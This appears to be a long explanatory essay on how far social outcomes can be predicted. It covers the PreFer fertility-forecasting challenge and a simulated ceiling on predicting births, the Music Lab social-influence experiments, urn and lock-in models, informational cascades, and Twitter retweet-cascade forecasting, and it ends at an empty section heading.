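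When the organisers removed the two questions about fertility intentions from the winning survey model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The model's other variables, which a specialist might have picked as the main influences on fertility, were thus about as informative together as those two questions. A second model that searched thousands of variables for patterns fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so it did not find a substitute for the questions either.

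### Why 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable

Predictions from the survey had a much higher F1 than those from the registers, partly because a larger share of people in the survey had a child (22%, against 15% in the registers). Dropout made the survey's share too high. If a panel member reported a new baby in 2021 and then left, the organisers knew her outcome, but if she left after reporting no baby, they didn't and had to exclude her.

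F1 tends to rise when the outcome is more common. Suppose 22% of people had a child instead of 15%, while the best register model kept its recall of 64% and its false-alarm rate. A larger share of the people it flagged would have had a child, and its F1 would rise from 0.59 to about 0.65 without any improvement in the model.

The organisers corrected for this by looking up the missing outcomes in the registers. They then retrained the winning survey model on 1,688 people, of whom 15% had a child, and its F1 on the original test group fell to 0.68. When they also removed some parents from the test group so that its share of parents matched the registers, the score fell to 0.63. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.69, so the survey no longer had a clear advantage on this measure.

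A more direct comparison scored both models on the survey's test group. The survey model's average squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the survey model had trained on members of the same panel, who may differ from the population in ways it could learn. The safest conclusion is that registers on millions of people did not predict births better than a survey of about a thousand, probably because the survey asked about intentions to have children.

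Adding the register model's predicted probabilities to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. Some of the gain came from variables that only the registers had. The rest appeared only when the register model was trained on all of its roughly 4 million people; training it on 500,000 gave no improvement. But the test group had only 395 people, so gains of this size are uncertain.

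### More people, more models

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as it trains on more cases. The organisers retrained the best register model on random samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 when it trained on about as many people as the survey had. The score rose as the sample grew to about 100,000 people, but very little after that, even though millions more were available. The best survey model's curve flattened near 1,000 people, though the organisers could extend it only to 1,688.

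This is evidence against the most hopeful explanation of the Fragile Families results, that a much larger sample would have revealed strong patterns. For births, at least, the learning error from having too few cases seems to be small once a model is trained on 100,000 people. But the curve comes from a single model, a collection of decision trees that used about 100 hand-picked variables. The organisers acknowledge that a model that used every address, job and relative in the registers would have far more to learn and might keep improving with larger samples.

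Combining the submissions did not help, whether the organisers averaged the forecasts, trained another model on them, or added variables from some models to the winning model. The best five register models all missed the same 21% of parents, but as in the Fragile Families Challenge, shared errors do not prove that these cases were unpredictable.

Timing explains some of the missed births. The best register model most easily identified people who had a child at the start of 2021, many of whom were already expecting when the data ended. Its recall was much lower for births a few months later and continued to decline for births through the end of 2023. Someone who met the other parent only in 2022 may have looked like any other single person in the 2020 records.

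Two teams used methods designed for long life histories, and both scored 0.57, below the winner's 0.59. One team followed life2vec's approach and trained a new transformer on about 19 million Dutch life sequences, which included records of parents and partners. The other fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on "books of life", which described each person's history in ordinary prose.

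The language model's score is a poor measure of its ability to understand a life story. The team had added a sentence to each book giving the forecast of a separate decision-tree model, and reported that this forecast accounted for most of the performance. In another submission, the books contained the winning model's forecast instead, and the language model scored only 0.50, although copying the forecast would have given 0.59.

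The test conditions also put these methods at a disadvantage. The registers are confidential, so teams had to work on a secure supercomputer with limited time on the specialised chips that language models need. The books were only about three pages long and mostly covered basic demographic facts, the latest household and the last ten addresses. A larger model that could process a full history might predict better.

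Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in Germany. In *LifeSentence*, they fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the histories of about 65,000 members of a long-running household panel. They cut each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event, such as a marriage, birth, new job or diagnosis, and the age at which it happened. The model predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method. It predicted both the event and the age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. A transformer trained from scratch on the same panel did worst at predicting the event, at 50.4%, which suggests that what a language model has already learned from text helps when the sample is small.

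The improvement in timing is large, but the task is different from PreFer's. The model is given that some event comes next, and certain events follow others almost automatically. Liu and colleagues give the example of military service, whose start is nearly always followed by its end. PreFer forecasters had to predict whether a birth would happen at all within a fixed three-year period. The German result is a good reason to try larger language models on that question, but we can't infer from it how they would score.

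### A simulated ceiling

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* estimates an upper limit on how well any forecast could predict births. Because researchers cannot rerun people's lives, the estimate comes from a simulation of the biology of reproduction.

The organisers created an artificial population by drawing repeatedly from 1,231 women in the survey. Only age, having a partner, and intending to have a child within three years mattered. Each woman's intention never changed. Partnered women who intended to have a child started trying at once and never stopped, while single women had no children.

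Chance then entered the simulation in three ways. Each woman received a random level of fertility and a random age at which it would end, and these determined her probability of conceiving in a given month. Each conception led to a live birth with a probability that depended on the woman's age. Finally, among women who had a partner but did not want a child, the simulation picked some at random to have one because contraception failed.

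An example shows why the first two matter. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth. They have about 27 months to conceive if the child is to be born within three years. The chance that they fail every month is 0.95^27, or about 25%. A forecaster who knew everything about the couple's plans and fertility would predict a child and be wrong about one time in four.

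The last step was to fit a model to part of the artificial population and test it on the rest. The model's inputs included all three characteristics that affected the outcome, so its remaining errors came from the simulated chance. A different type of model gave almost the same results.

How well any model could predict births depends heavily on contraceptive failure. An estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of these happen because people use contraception incorrectly or not at all, which may be partly predictable. If random failures account for only 1% of births, the highest achievable F1 is 0.94 for a group like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. If they account for all 17%, the limits fall to 0.86 and 0.88. Recall falls most, from 98% to 83% in the survey version, because no model can predict whose contraception will fail.

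These ceilings may be too low. Genetic or environmental data might explain some of the differences in fertility and miscarriage that the simulation treats as luck, and the risk of an unplanned birth varies with age, education and income. But the organisers think the ceilings are more likely to be too high. The simulation assumes that couples conceive fairly easily, never separate, never change their minds and never delay. It also leaves out other chance events, such as losing a job or meeting a partner.

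The ceiling of 0.88 also assumes that the forecaster knows everyone's intentions, which no register records. The best possible F1 from the registers alone could therefore be well below 0.88, so a research team cannot use the gap between 0.59 and 0.88 to estimate how much a better model of the same records might improve the score.

For the survey, the gap between the best model and the ceiling is 0.10 to 0.18. To close it, a model would have to raise its recall from 66% to at least 83% without losing precision. Over five rounds of competition, recall among the more precise models rose by only eight points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test group contained only about 88 people who had a child. The confidence interval for the best model, 0.68 to 0.83, slightly overlaps the interval for the lowest ceiling, 0.81 to 0.92.

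Nobody has established what accounts for this gap. In the simulation, people acted exactly on their intentions. In the real survey, a forecast that assumed people would do what they said scored 0.62, so much of the difficulty must come from plans that change or fail for reasons other than the biology of conception. Some of those reasons might be predictable, such as a health problem that the survey missed or a relationship already close to ending. Others, such as an unexpected job loss, may be impossible for any realistic forecaster to predict. The simulation cannot separate the two kinds of reason, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is luck and how much better data could close.

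The organisers propose repeating the register task with later cohorts and newer methods. If a new model scored higher on the existing records, that would show that some of the present error was reducible.

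## How identical songs fared differently in the Music Lab's parallel worlds

Researchers can run a small market several times, which they cannot do with people's lives. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes a website called the Music Lab that offered the same 48 songs to separate groups of people. Different songs became popular in different groups, and the groups diverged more when people could see what earlier members had downloaded. Later researchers have disputed how long such differences last.

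### The songs and the eight worlds

Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005, with a total of 14,341 participants. Most came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs. Participants clicked on a title to hear the song, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

The songs had to be unfamiliar so that existing reputations would not influence listeners. Salganik and colleagues drew bands at random from a music-hosting site and excluded any that had toured widely or attracted many visitors online. A student-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of the remaining bands or songs.

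The website randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. In these influence worlds, people also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs, download counts of zero and, because of the random assignment, the same kind of audience.

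In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, people in the influence worlds saw one column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. The independent group also saw the songs in one column, but in random order and without download counts.

Participants played fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, and at least half downloaded nothing. The early download counts in each world therefore came from a few people, most of whom had heard only a small share of the songs.

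### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, its fraction of all downloads in a world. To measure how unequal the shares were, they used the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

Here mᵢ is the market share of song i and S is the number of songs. G is the average gap between two songs' shares, divided by twice the average share. If every song has the same share, G is 0. Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% have a G of 0.25. If one of 48 songs got every download, G would be 0.98.

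Unpredictability concerns the same song in different worlds. For each song, Salganik and colleagues took the gap between its market shares in two worlds and averaged this over all pairs of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢ,ⱼ − mᵢ,ₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

A song with shares of 2, 5 and 8% in three worlds has gaps of 3, 6 and 3 percentage points between pairs of worlds, so its u, the average gap, is 4 points. With eight worlds, there are 28 pairs. The overall measure, U, is the average of u across all songs.

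Some of this variation would occur even without social influence. An influence world in the first experiment had about 830 downloads, so a song with an average share would receive about 17. Chance alone would make its share differ between two worlds by roughly half a percentage point. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as each influence world, split it randomly into halves 1,000 times, and calculated U between the halves.

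In both experiments, all eight influence worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the independent group, and U was higher among the influence worlds than between the independent halves. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). Both measures were higher in the second experiment, where the list was sorted by popularity. Salganik and colleagues published the Gini coefficients and U only as bars in charts, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their exact size.

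The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did poorly in an influence world and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere, even near the top in one world and near the bottom in another.

Which songs were hardest to predict depends on how success is measured. The best songs varied most in market share, because a hit has more downloads to gain or lose, while songs in the middle varied most in rank, because many had similar download totals and a few downloads could move them several places.

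Salganik and colleagues suggest that social influence explains why experts often fail to pick hits. As it grows, people within one world agree more about which songs are good, so the winners seem obvious in retrospect. But the winners also vary more from world to world, which makes them harder to predict. A publisher who sees only one history might conclude that a bestseller was bound to succeed.

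They call this unpredictability inherent to the process and argue that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. This is right for a forecaster who knows only the songs' quality and the general makeup of the audience, because those were the same in every world. A forecaster who also knew each person's tastes and the order in which people would arrive could presumably do better, but no record company could realistically learn all that, so the error is irreducible for its purposes.

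### Popularity or position on the page

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within them because participants were randomly assigned only within each experiment. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second because Salganik and colleagues recruited from different parts of Bolt. They doubt that this difference substantially affected the results, but the design cannot rule it out.

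The sorted list in the second experiment also makes its results harder to interpret, because a popular song had both a high count and a place at the top of a column that people had to scroll through. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reviews several attempts to separate the two effects. Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the impact of social influence, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did. The first Music Lab experiment is therefore the better test of popularity information alone, because its random grid gave no song a better position. The counts still made success more unequal and less predictable in that experiment.

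According to Epstein and colleagues, Krumme and colleagues found that the counts influenced which songs people chose to play, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If so, the Music Lab mainly shows that popularity directs attention. People may have judged the songs they heard much as they would have alone, but never heard others they would have liked more.

This would explain why Antenore and colleagues found no effect of social influence in a laboratory version with only ten songs. Participants had time to try them all, so they didn't need to rely on other people's choices. The Music Lab effect may require a long list of options, which matters if we want to apply it to a question with two answers.

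Epstein and colleagues also ran a replication using AI-generated pictures that each blended two animals, such as a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Visitors voted for the pictures they liked. In half of the 16 worlds, each picture showed its vote count and grew in proportion to it. In the other half, the counts were hidden and the pictures were all the same size. Some worlds showed the pictures in a sorted list, and others showed all 60 together in a "cloud".

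With social influence, the average Gini coefficient in the list worlds rose from about 0.62 to 0.70, and the average gap in market share between worlds rose from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. In several of the worlds with visible counts, the favourites were mostly sea creatures without eyes, a nose or a head, while in most other worlds they were animals with ordinary faces.

This experiment is a useful extension to a different kind of item, but its evidence is weaker than the original's. Only 549 people voted, or about 34 per world, because the pandemic reduced publicity and Epstein and colleagues stopped early. They also changed their preregistered measure of unpredictability. Their test treats the six pairs of worlds in each condition as separate observations, although each world belongs to three of those pairs, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The cloud also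 did not fully separate popularity from position, since the pictures with the most votes were the largest and usually sat near the centre.

The Music Lab also differed from a real music market, as Salganik and colleagues acknowledge. It had no advertising, critics or radio stations, and participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger outside the experiment. Real audiences also choose from far more than 48 songs, which the researchers thought would increase both inequality and unpredictability. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiments did not test them.

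### How an urn can produce a hit

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how two songs of identical quality can have very different success. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, one for each song. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Each ball represents a past download, and each new customer copies a randomly chosen earlier customer.

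After two draws, the chance that both were red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So zero, one and two red draws are equally likely. The same is true for any number of draws n. A particular sequence with k red draws has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives:

P(k red draws out of n) = 1/(n + 1)

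This does not depend on k. As the draws continue, the share of red balls in any one urn settles down, because each new ball changes it less, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Someone who saw only one urn, settled at 80% red, might reasonably but wrongly conclude that customers preferred red.

If two people run the process separately, their final shares of red will differ by 1/3 on average, the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1. In the Music Lab's notation, u is 1/3, even though both urns started with the same two balls.

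The urn also shows how much an early-observation forecast can gain. Before the first draw, the best forecast is 50% red for every urn. That is also the overall average, so R² is 0. After n draws, the best forecast of the final share is the current share of red balls, and across many urns its R² is:

R² = n / (n + 2)

| Draws observed | R² of the best forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
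| 100 | 0.98 |

After ten draws, R² is 10/12, even if thousands of draws remain. If eight of the ten were red, the urn holds nine red balls and three blue, so the best forecast is 75% red. The colours do not differ in quality, so the forecaster has learned only about the early accidents on which the outcome depends, which makes this a case of pure path dependence.

### Adding a better song

The effect of a song's quality depends on when that quality matters. Suppose it gives red only a head start, so the urn begins with two red balls and one blue. Red's final share now averages two-thirds, but it can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, and blue ends up with the majority in one run out of four because later draws do nothing to correct an unlucky start. If half of a large set of urns start with an extra red ball and half with an extra blue one, a forecaster who knows which colour has the extra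 ball can predict red's final share with an R² of only 1/3.

The result is different if quality matters at every draw. Suppose customers choose a song to play in proportion to its popularity, as in Krumme and colleagues' account, but playing red is 10% more likely to lead to a download than playing blue. Red then tends to gain on blue whatever their current shares. With enough customers, red's share approaches 100%, so a forecaster who knows in advance which song is better can predict the eventual winner.

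"Enough" may be a very large number, though. With a 10% advantage, the ratio of red to blue balls grows roughly as the eleventh root of the number of red balls, so the number of red balls must grow about two-thousandfold for the ratio to double. A slightly better song could still trail for longer than anyone keeps listening to it.

### Turning the rankings upside down

In 2008, Salganik and Watts published a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants that tested how well good songs could recover. They showed participants the true download counts at first, then inverted the counts in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts, and the website added new downloads to them.

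Most of the false rankings became self-fulfilling. Songs with inflated counts attracted downloads they would not otherwise have had, while many songs whose counts had been lowered stayed low in the rankings. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, so the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. Epstein and colleagues note that the false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity and reduced total downloads. Perhaps people left sooner because the songs at the top of the list were worse.

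In the first of the two urns with a better song, a false start would have been permanent. The best songs recovered, which suggests that quality kept mattering after the inversion, as it does in the second urn. It remained unclear whether the other songs would also have recovered if the experiment had run longer.

### Van de Rijt's case for self-correction

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that they probably would have. He considers a choice between two options, A and B, where fewer people would choose A if they decided alone. A can keep an accidental lead only if the next person's chance of choosing A is at least as high as A's share so far. If 80% of people have chosen A but only 70% of newcomers do, A's share will fall, and the smaller majority will then persuade fewer people.

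In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A independently, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once a second group as large as the first has chosen, A's overall share falls to 75%. Fewer than half of the next group choose it, and A's share eventually returns to 15%.

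This kind of correction can be slow. Suppose the false start consists of 20 choices, 19 of them for A. By the same rule, A's expected share would fall below half after about 85 more choices, but it would not come within five points of 15% until more than 5,000 people had chosen. A forecaster who knew everyone's private preferences could name the eventual winner from the start but still be badly wrong about the shares for a long time.

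Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier studies and found that people's response to popularity was consistently too weak to sustain it. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, for example, people judged which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give an obviously wrong answer. When the actors were unanimous, 37% of participants gave that answer, compared with 9% when one person dissented.

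For the 2006 Music Lab experiments, he compared the ranking of songs in each world with their ranking in the independent group, separately for the first and second halves of the downloads. He also calculated a benchmark by drawing samples of similar size from the independent group itself. These are the average rank correlations across the eight worlds, where 1 would mean identical rankings:

| | First half | Second half | Benchmark, second half |
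|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The benchmark is well below 1 because each sample contains few downloads per song. Some of the apparent gap between quality and success in the Music Lab must therefore come from measurement error, which a larger independent group would have reduced. Quality here means popularity among site visitors who saw no download counts, so an older audience might have ranked the songs differently.

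Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete by the second half. The figures fit this conclusion in the first experiment, but less well in the second, where a gap of about 0.09 remained. In one world of the second experiment, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and the song that was most popular in all seven other worlds trailed another song throughout. He acknowledges that this case conflicts with his claim. The sorted list used in the second experiment also resembles a real bestseller chart more closely than a random grid does.

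He found more support in the 2008 data. The inversion gave the worse song the higher count in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in both worlds the worse song's advantage shrank in all of those 20. Among the second half of participants, the song that had fallen from first to last place beat the one that replaced it by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, though by only 75 to 74 in the other. This is consistent with Salganik and Watts's finding that false popularity was self-fulfilling for most songs, because a false count can win a song many extra downloads without keeping it ahead of a better one forever.

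Because all these experiments ended early, van de Rijt ran a longer one on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. He asked 5,068 people to choose between the options in up to seven pairs, including two wallpapers, two modern artworks and two environmental proposals. People who saw no vote counts chose the less popular option 31 to 41% of the time. For the main group, he gave that option a false lead, with over 100 votes against fewer than ten for the other. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time, but later ones chose it less often, and it lost its majority in all seven pairs.

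In a further condition, participants could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the program recorded it as the participant's choice. The less popular option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Van de Rijt infers that when bad products or ideas stay dominant, restricted access to the alternatives is a more likely cause than a strong urge to copy. He mentions media coverage that concentrates on famous people, technologies that are more useful when others have them, and penalties for breaking a norm.

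That list limits how far his conclusion applies to moral opinion. Wallpaper does not become more attractive because everyone else owns it, and nobody punishes the few people who prefer a different one. People who dissent from a moral consensus may lose friends or face prosecution, so a mistaken consensus could last even if most people privately disagreed with it.

Van de Rijt does not dispute the original finding about U, which measures how much a song's success differs between worlds. He claims only that better songs eventually overtake worse ones. His argument is therefore much more reassuring to someone who wants to know which of two songs will win than to a record company deciding how many copies to press.

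### When a narrow lead is enough

Van de Rijt later helped to work out when correction fails. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) describes social influence with a curve, f(x), the probability that the next person chooses A when A's share so far is x. In the Pólya urn, f(x) = x everywhere, so A's share has no tendency to rise or fall. In most real cases, the curve crosses the diagonal line f(x) = x at one or more points, and A's share eventually settles at one of the points where the curve passes from above the line to below it.

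If there is only one such point, the outcome does not depend on early accidents. But if the curve rises above the diagonal to the right of 50%, there is a second point where the outcome can settle, with the less appealing option holding a lasting majority. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call this lock-in. The same two options could then end with A ahead in one world and B ahead in another.

They show that lock-in is possible whenever a narrow lead has a large enough effect. Let d be the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are tied. Let M, the marginal majority effect, be the jump in A's chance of being chosen as it goes from just behind to just ahead. The condition is:

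M > d

Suppose that 45% of people choose A when the options are tied, so d is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If 55% choose A when it is slightly ahead and 35% when it is slightly behind, M is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. Once A gets ahead, more than half of newcomers choose it, so its share can settle at 55% if the size of the lead makes no further difference. The same process could also have settled at 35%. If M were 0.06, only 48% would choose A when it was slightly ahead, so it would soon lose its lead.

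Most earlier models assumed that influence grows gradually with the size of the majority. In those models, lock-in usually means nearly everyone eventually chooses the same option. A marginal majority effect allows a slim majority to last, so a population can stay split 55 to 45 in favour of an option that most of its members would have rejected on their own.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. They counted a question as showing lock-in if the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world. This happened for 27 of the 28 questions where M exceeded d, and for only five of the other 29. Van de Rijt's seven choices had shown no lock-in because one option happened to be much more appealing in every case where a narrow lead had a substantial effect.

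The test has some weaknesses. In one experiment, on trivia questions, the worlds that counted had only 100 people each, so some of the majorities might have reversed later. Many of the lock-ins came from a political experiment that told participants which party was more in favour of a statement but not by how much, so a narrow lead had to have the same effect as a large one. Outside experiments, people usually have some idea of how large a majority is, although many participants in the other two experiments still responded mainly to which option was ahead.

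The condition suggests what a forecaster should measure before a process begins. If people's independent preferences lean strongly one way and a narrow lead sways few of them, a poll of people who have not seen one another's answers should usually identify the eventual majority. If people are almost evenly divided and many will side with whichever option is ahead, even a perfectly accurate poll of this kind could fail to show which option will win.

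## How far the size of a cascade can be forecast

Researchers use "information cascade" for two different things. In an informational cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own private evidence. A sharing cascade is a chain of reposts. People may repost a photo because they like it, so a sharing cascade need not involve an informational cascade. Both are hard to forecast before they begin and much easier once a few people have acted.

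### How a crowd that reasons well can be wrong

Listeners in the Music Lab could reasonably disagree about which song was best. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a crowd can settle on the wrong option even when there is a right answer and everyone reasons perfectly.

In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed. Adopting is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, and at the start both are equally likely. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right choice with probability p. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

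Suppose the people are farmers whose signals are right 70% of the time. The first farmer has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she adopts the seed, the second farmer can infer that her signal was favourable. If his own signal is favourable, he adopts the seed too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If the first two farmers have both adopted, the third should adopt too, regardless of his own signal. The first farmer's signal must have been favourable, and the second's probably was, so together their choices imply a 75% chance that adopting is right. An unfavourable signal of his own would lower this to 57%, which is still more than half. The fourth farmer learns nothing from the third's choice, because he would have adopted either way. She therefore faces the same decision and also adopts, as does everyone after her, even if most of their signals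 are unfavourable.

If the first two farmers choose differently, their signals must have been opposite. The third farmer is then in the same position as the first, and the process starts again.

When adopting is right, these are the chances after two farmers:

- both adopt: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
- both reject: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195
- they differ: 0.21

Since the process starts again whenever they differ, the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the right choice is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. The general formula is:

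P(right) = p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The crowd settles on the wrong choice the other 25% of the time. It usually settles quickly. The chance that farmers are still using their own signals after ten decisions is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

A farmer who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so copying adds only about five percentage points. If the farmers could see one another's signals, a large crowd would almost certainly find the right answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that seeing only others' choices always gives less than half the improvement that seeing their signals would. In this example it gives less than a fifth.

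Someone who forecasts the crowd's choice before anyone decides will often be wrong, even if she knows that adopting is right and that signals are 70% accurate. Her best forecast is adoption, which will be wrong one time in four. Over many such questions, half of them with adoption as the right answer, her R² would be only 0.26. She errs because she does not know which signals the first few farmers will receive, or in what order. Everyone adopts if two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, but everyone rejects if the same four signals arrive in the opposite order.

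A forecaster who knows nothing about the seed but sees the first two farmers' choices does much better. The two farmers agree 79% of the time, which makes the outcome certain. When they differ, she has to guess. Overall she is right about 90% of the time, and her R² is 0.79.

These figures depend on details that a real forecaster might not know. If farmers with balanced evidence always followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the crowd would be right 84% of the time. If the first farmer's signal were slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second farmer would copy her, and the whole crowd would be right only as often as she was. Cascades may not form when choices can vary by degree. The amount of land a farmer chooses to plant reveals something about her signal, so later farmers can keep learning.

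A wrong choice also need not last, because farmers who adopt after a cascade has started add no evidence to the two choices that started it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, slightly weaker than a single private signal, can be enough to make people consult their own signals again. When signals are 75% accurate and no public evidence arrives, the crowd is in the right cascade after 1,000 decisions 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if public evidence arrives once on average during those decisions, and to 98% if it arrives ten times. A forecaster who knows the right answer becomes more accurate in the same way, so the limit on prediction depends on how much evidence will become public before the date the forecast is for.

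They suggest that this fragility may help explain sudden changes in custom. One of their examples is unmarried couples living together, which Americans considered scandalous in the 1950s and hardly noticed by the 1980s. But the model leaves out the penalties for dissent that can keep a moral consensus in place.

### Forecasting retweets in advance

Martin and colleagues used Twitter's record of retweets to test how well the size of a sharing cascade can be forecast before it starts. They collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites, such as news, video and shopping sites, and counted retweets until the end of March. Removing likely spam left 852 million tweets by 51 million users. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. The most accurate method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many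 decision trees.

The researchers gave the models several groups of facts, all available before the tweet went out. Facts about the content included the website, the subject, the time of the tweet, and how often people had retweeted the same link before. With these alone, R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers and the age of the account, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. When the researchers added the average number of retweets for the user's last 200 tweets, R² rose to 0.42.

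The user's past success alone predicted cascade size almost as well as all the facts together, even when those included a measure of whether the tweet was on the user's usual topic. The highest R² was 0.48, on a subset of 183 million tweets for which all the facts were available.

A user's past success reflects the size of her audience and the appeal of what she usually posts, but also earlier luck, since one lucky hit can bring thousands of new followers. The model could therefore predict that a celebrity's next link would do well, but it could not predict well which of her links would do best.

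The earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, which had an R² of about 0.34, also found that the user's past success was by far the most informative predictor and that facts about the content added little. The rise from 0.34 to 0.48 may reflect better data and methods, but the studies used different tweets from different years. Martin and colleagues point out that such differences make it nearly impossible to tell from published scores whether forecasts are improving.

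These R² values also depend heavily on a few very large cascades. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in the 2015 data had ten or more retweets, while a few had many thousands. Suppose 999 messages get three retweets each and one gets 3,000. A forecaster who predicts three for every message is exactly right 99.9% of the time, yet her R² is about zero, because nearly all the variation comes from the message she missed. A low R² for cascade size mainly means that the forecaster cannot predict which cascades will be very large, or how large.

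Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is luck, because a simple model using one fact did nearly as well as a complex model using many. This inference is weak because their measures of content were crude. They classified a link by its website, a broad subject category and the words in its title, so a brilliant article and a dull one on the same subject could look identical. Adding several poor measures of content would not help much even if content were important. The result shows that the additional facts they used barely improved the predictions, and the Fragile Families Challenge found something similar about its survey data.

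### The ceiling in a simulated network

To study luck more directly, Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of 7 million users in which a few had enormous followings, as on Twitter. One user posts a message, and each neighbour has the same chance of sharing it. Anyone who shares it exposes their own neighbours, and the cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

In this simulation, a message's quality is its reproduction number, the average number of additional people each sharer causes to share it. Values between 0.2 and 0.3 produced cascades about as large, on average, as the real ones.

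The researchers could then do what is impossible on Twitter: have the same user start the same message 1,000 times. They did this for 10,000 users and 800 levels of quality, which made 8 billion cascades. Any variation among the 1,000 repeats was luck, so subtracting its share of the total variation from 1 gives the ceiling for a forecaster who knew the user and the exact quality. The researchers also calculated the ceiling for a forecaster who had only an estimate of the quality. These are some of the results:

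| What the forecaster knows about quality | Variation in quality between messages | Average reproduction number | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | None | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Exact value | 15% | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Estimate with 20% error | None | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Estimate with 30% error | None | 0.3 | Below 0.60 |

The percentages are standard deviations relative to the average reproduction number.

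R² can be 0.93 when all messages are equally good because most of the variation in size then comes from differences in audience, which the forecaster can see. She knows who starts each message, and a user with a million followers will nearly always reach more people than a user with a hundred.

Surprisingly, the ceiling falls when quality varies, even though the forecaster knows the quality of every message. In the simple formula s = f(q) + ε, more variation in quality would raise R² if luck affected all items equally, but in the simulation luck matters more for better messages. Martin and colleagues suggest that messages with high reproduction numbers produce larger cascades whose sizes also vary more, so a few very large, unpredictable cascades add most of the error.

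The results for estimated quality are harder to interpret. A forecaster who knew that all messages were equally good could ignore her estimates of their quality and predict just as well. The fall in R² presumably applies to a forecaster who doesn't know this and has to rely on her estimates. That case is more realistic, because nobody on Twitter knows a message's reproduction number beforehand, and an estimate with an error of 30% would be a good one.

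Martin and colleagues conclude that a realistic ceiling is probably close to the 0.48 they achieved. The simulation makes this plausible but does not establish it. They did not measure how much quality varies on Twitter, so the 15% in the table is only an illustration, and the ceiling could be higher or lower than 0.60. They also acknowledge that their simulated network had no close-knit groups of friends, that its users had unlimited attention, and that other models of how messages spread might give different numbers. The simulation shows more firmly that a forecaster can know the audience and the quality exactly and still be far from certain about the size of a cascade.

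### Watching the first reposts

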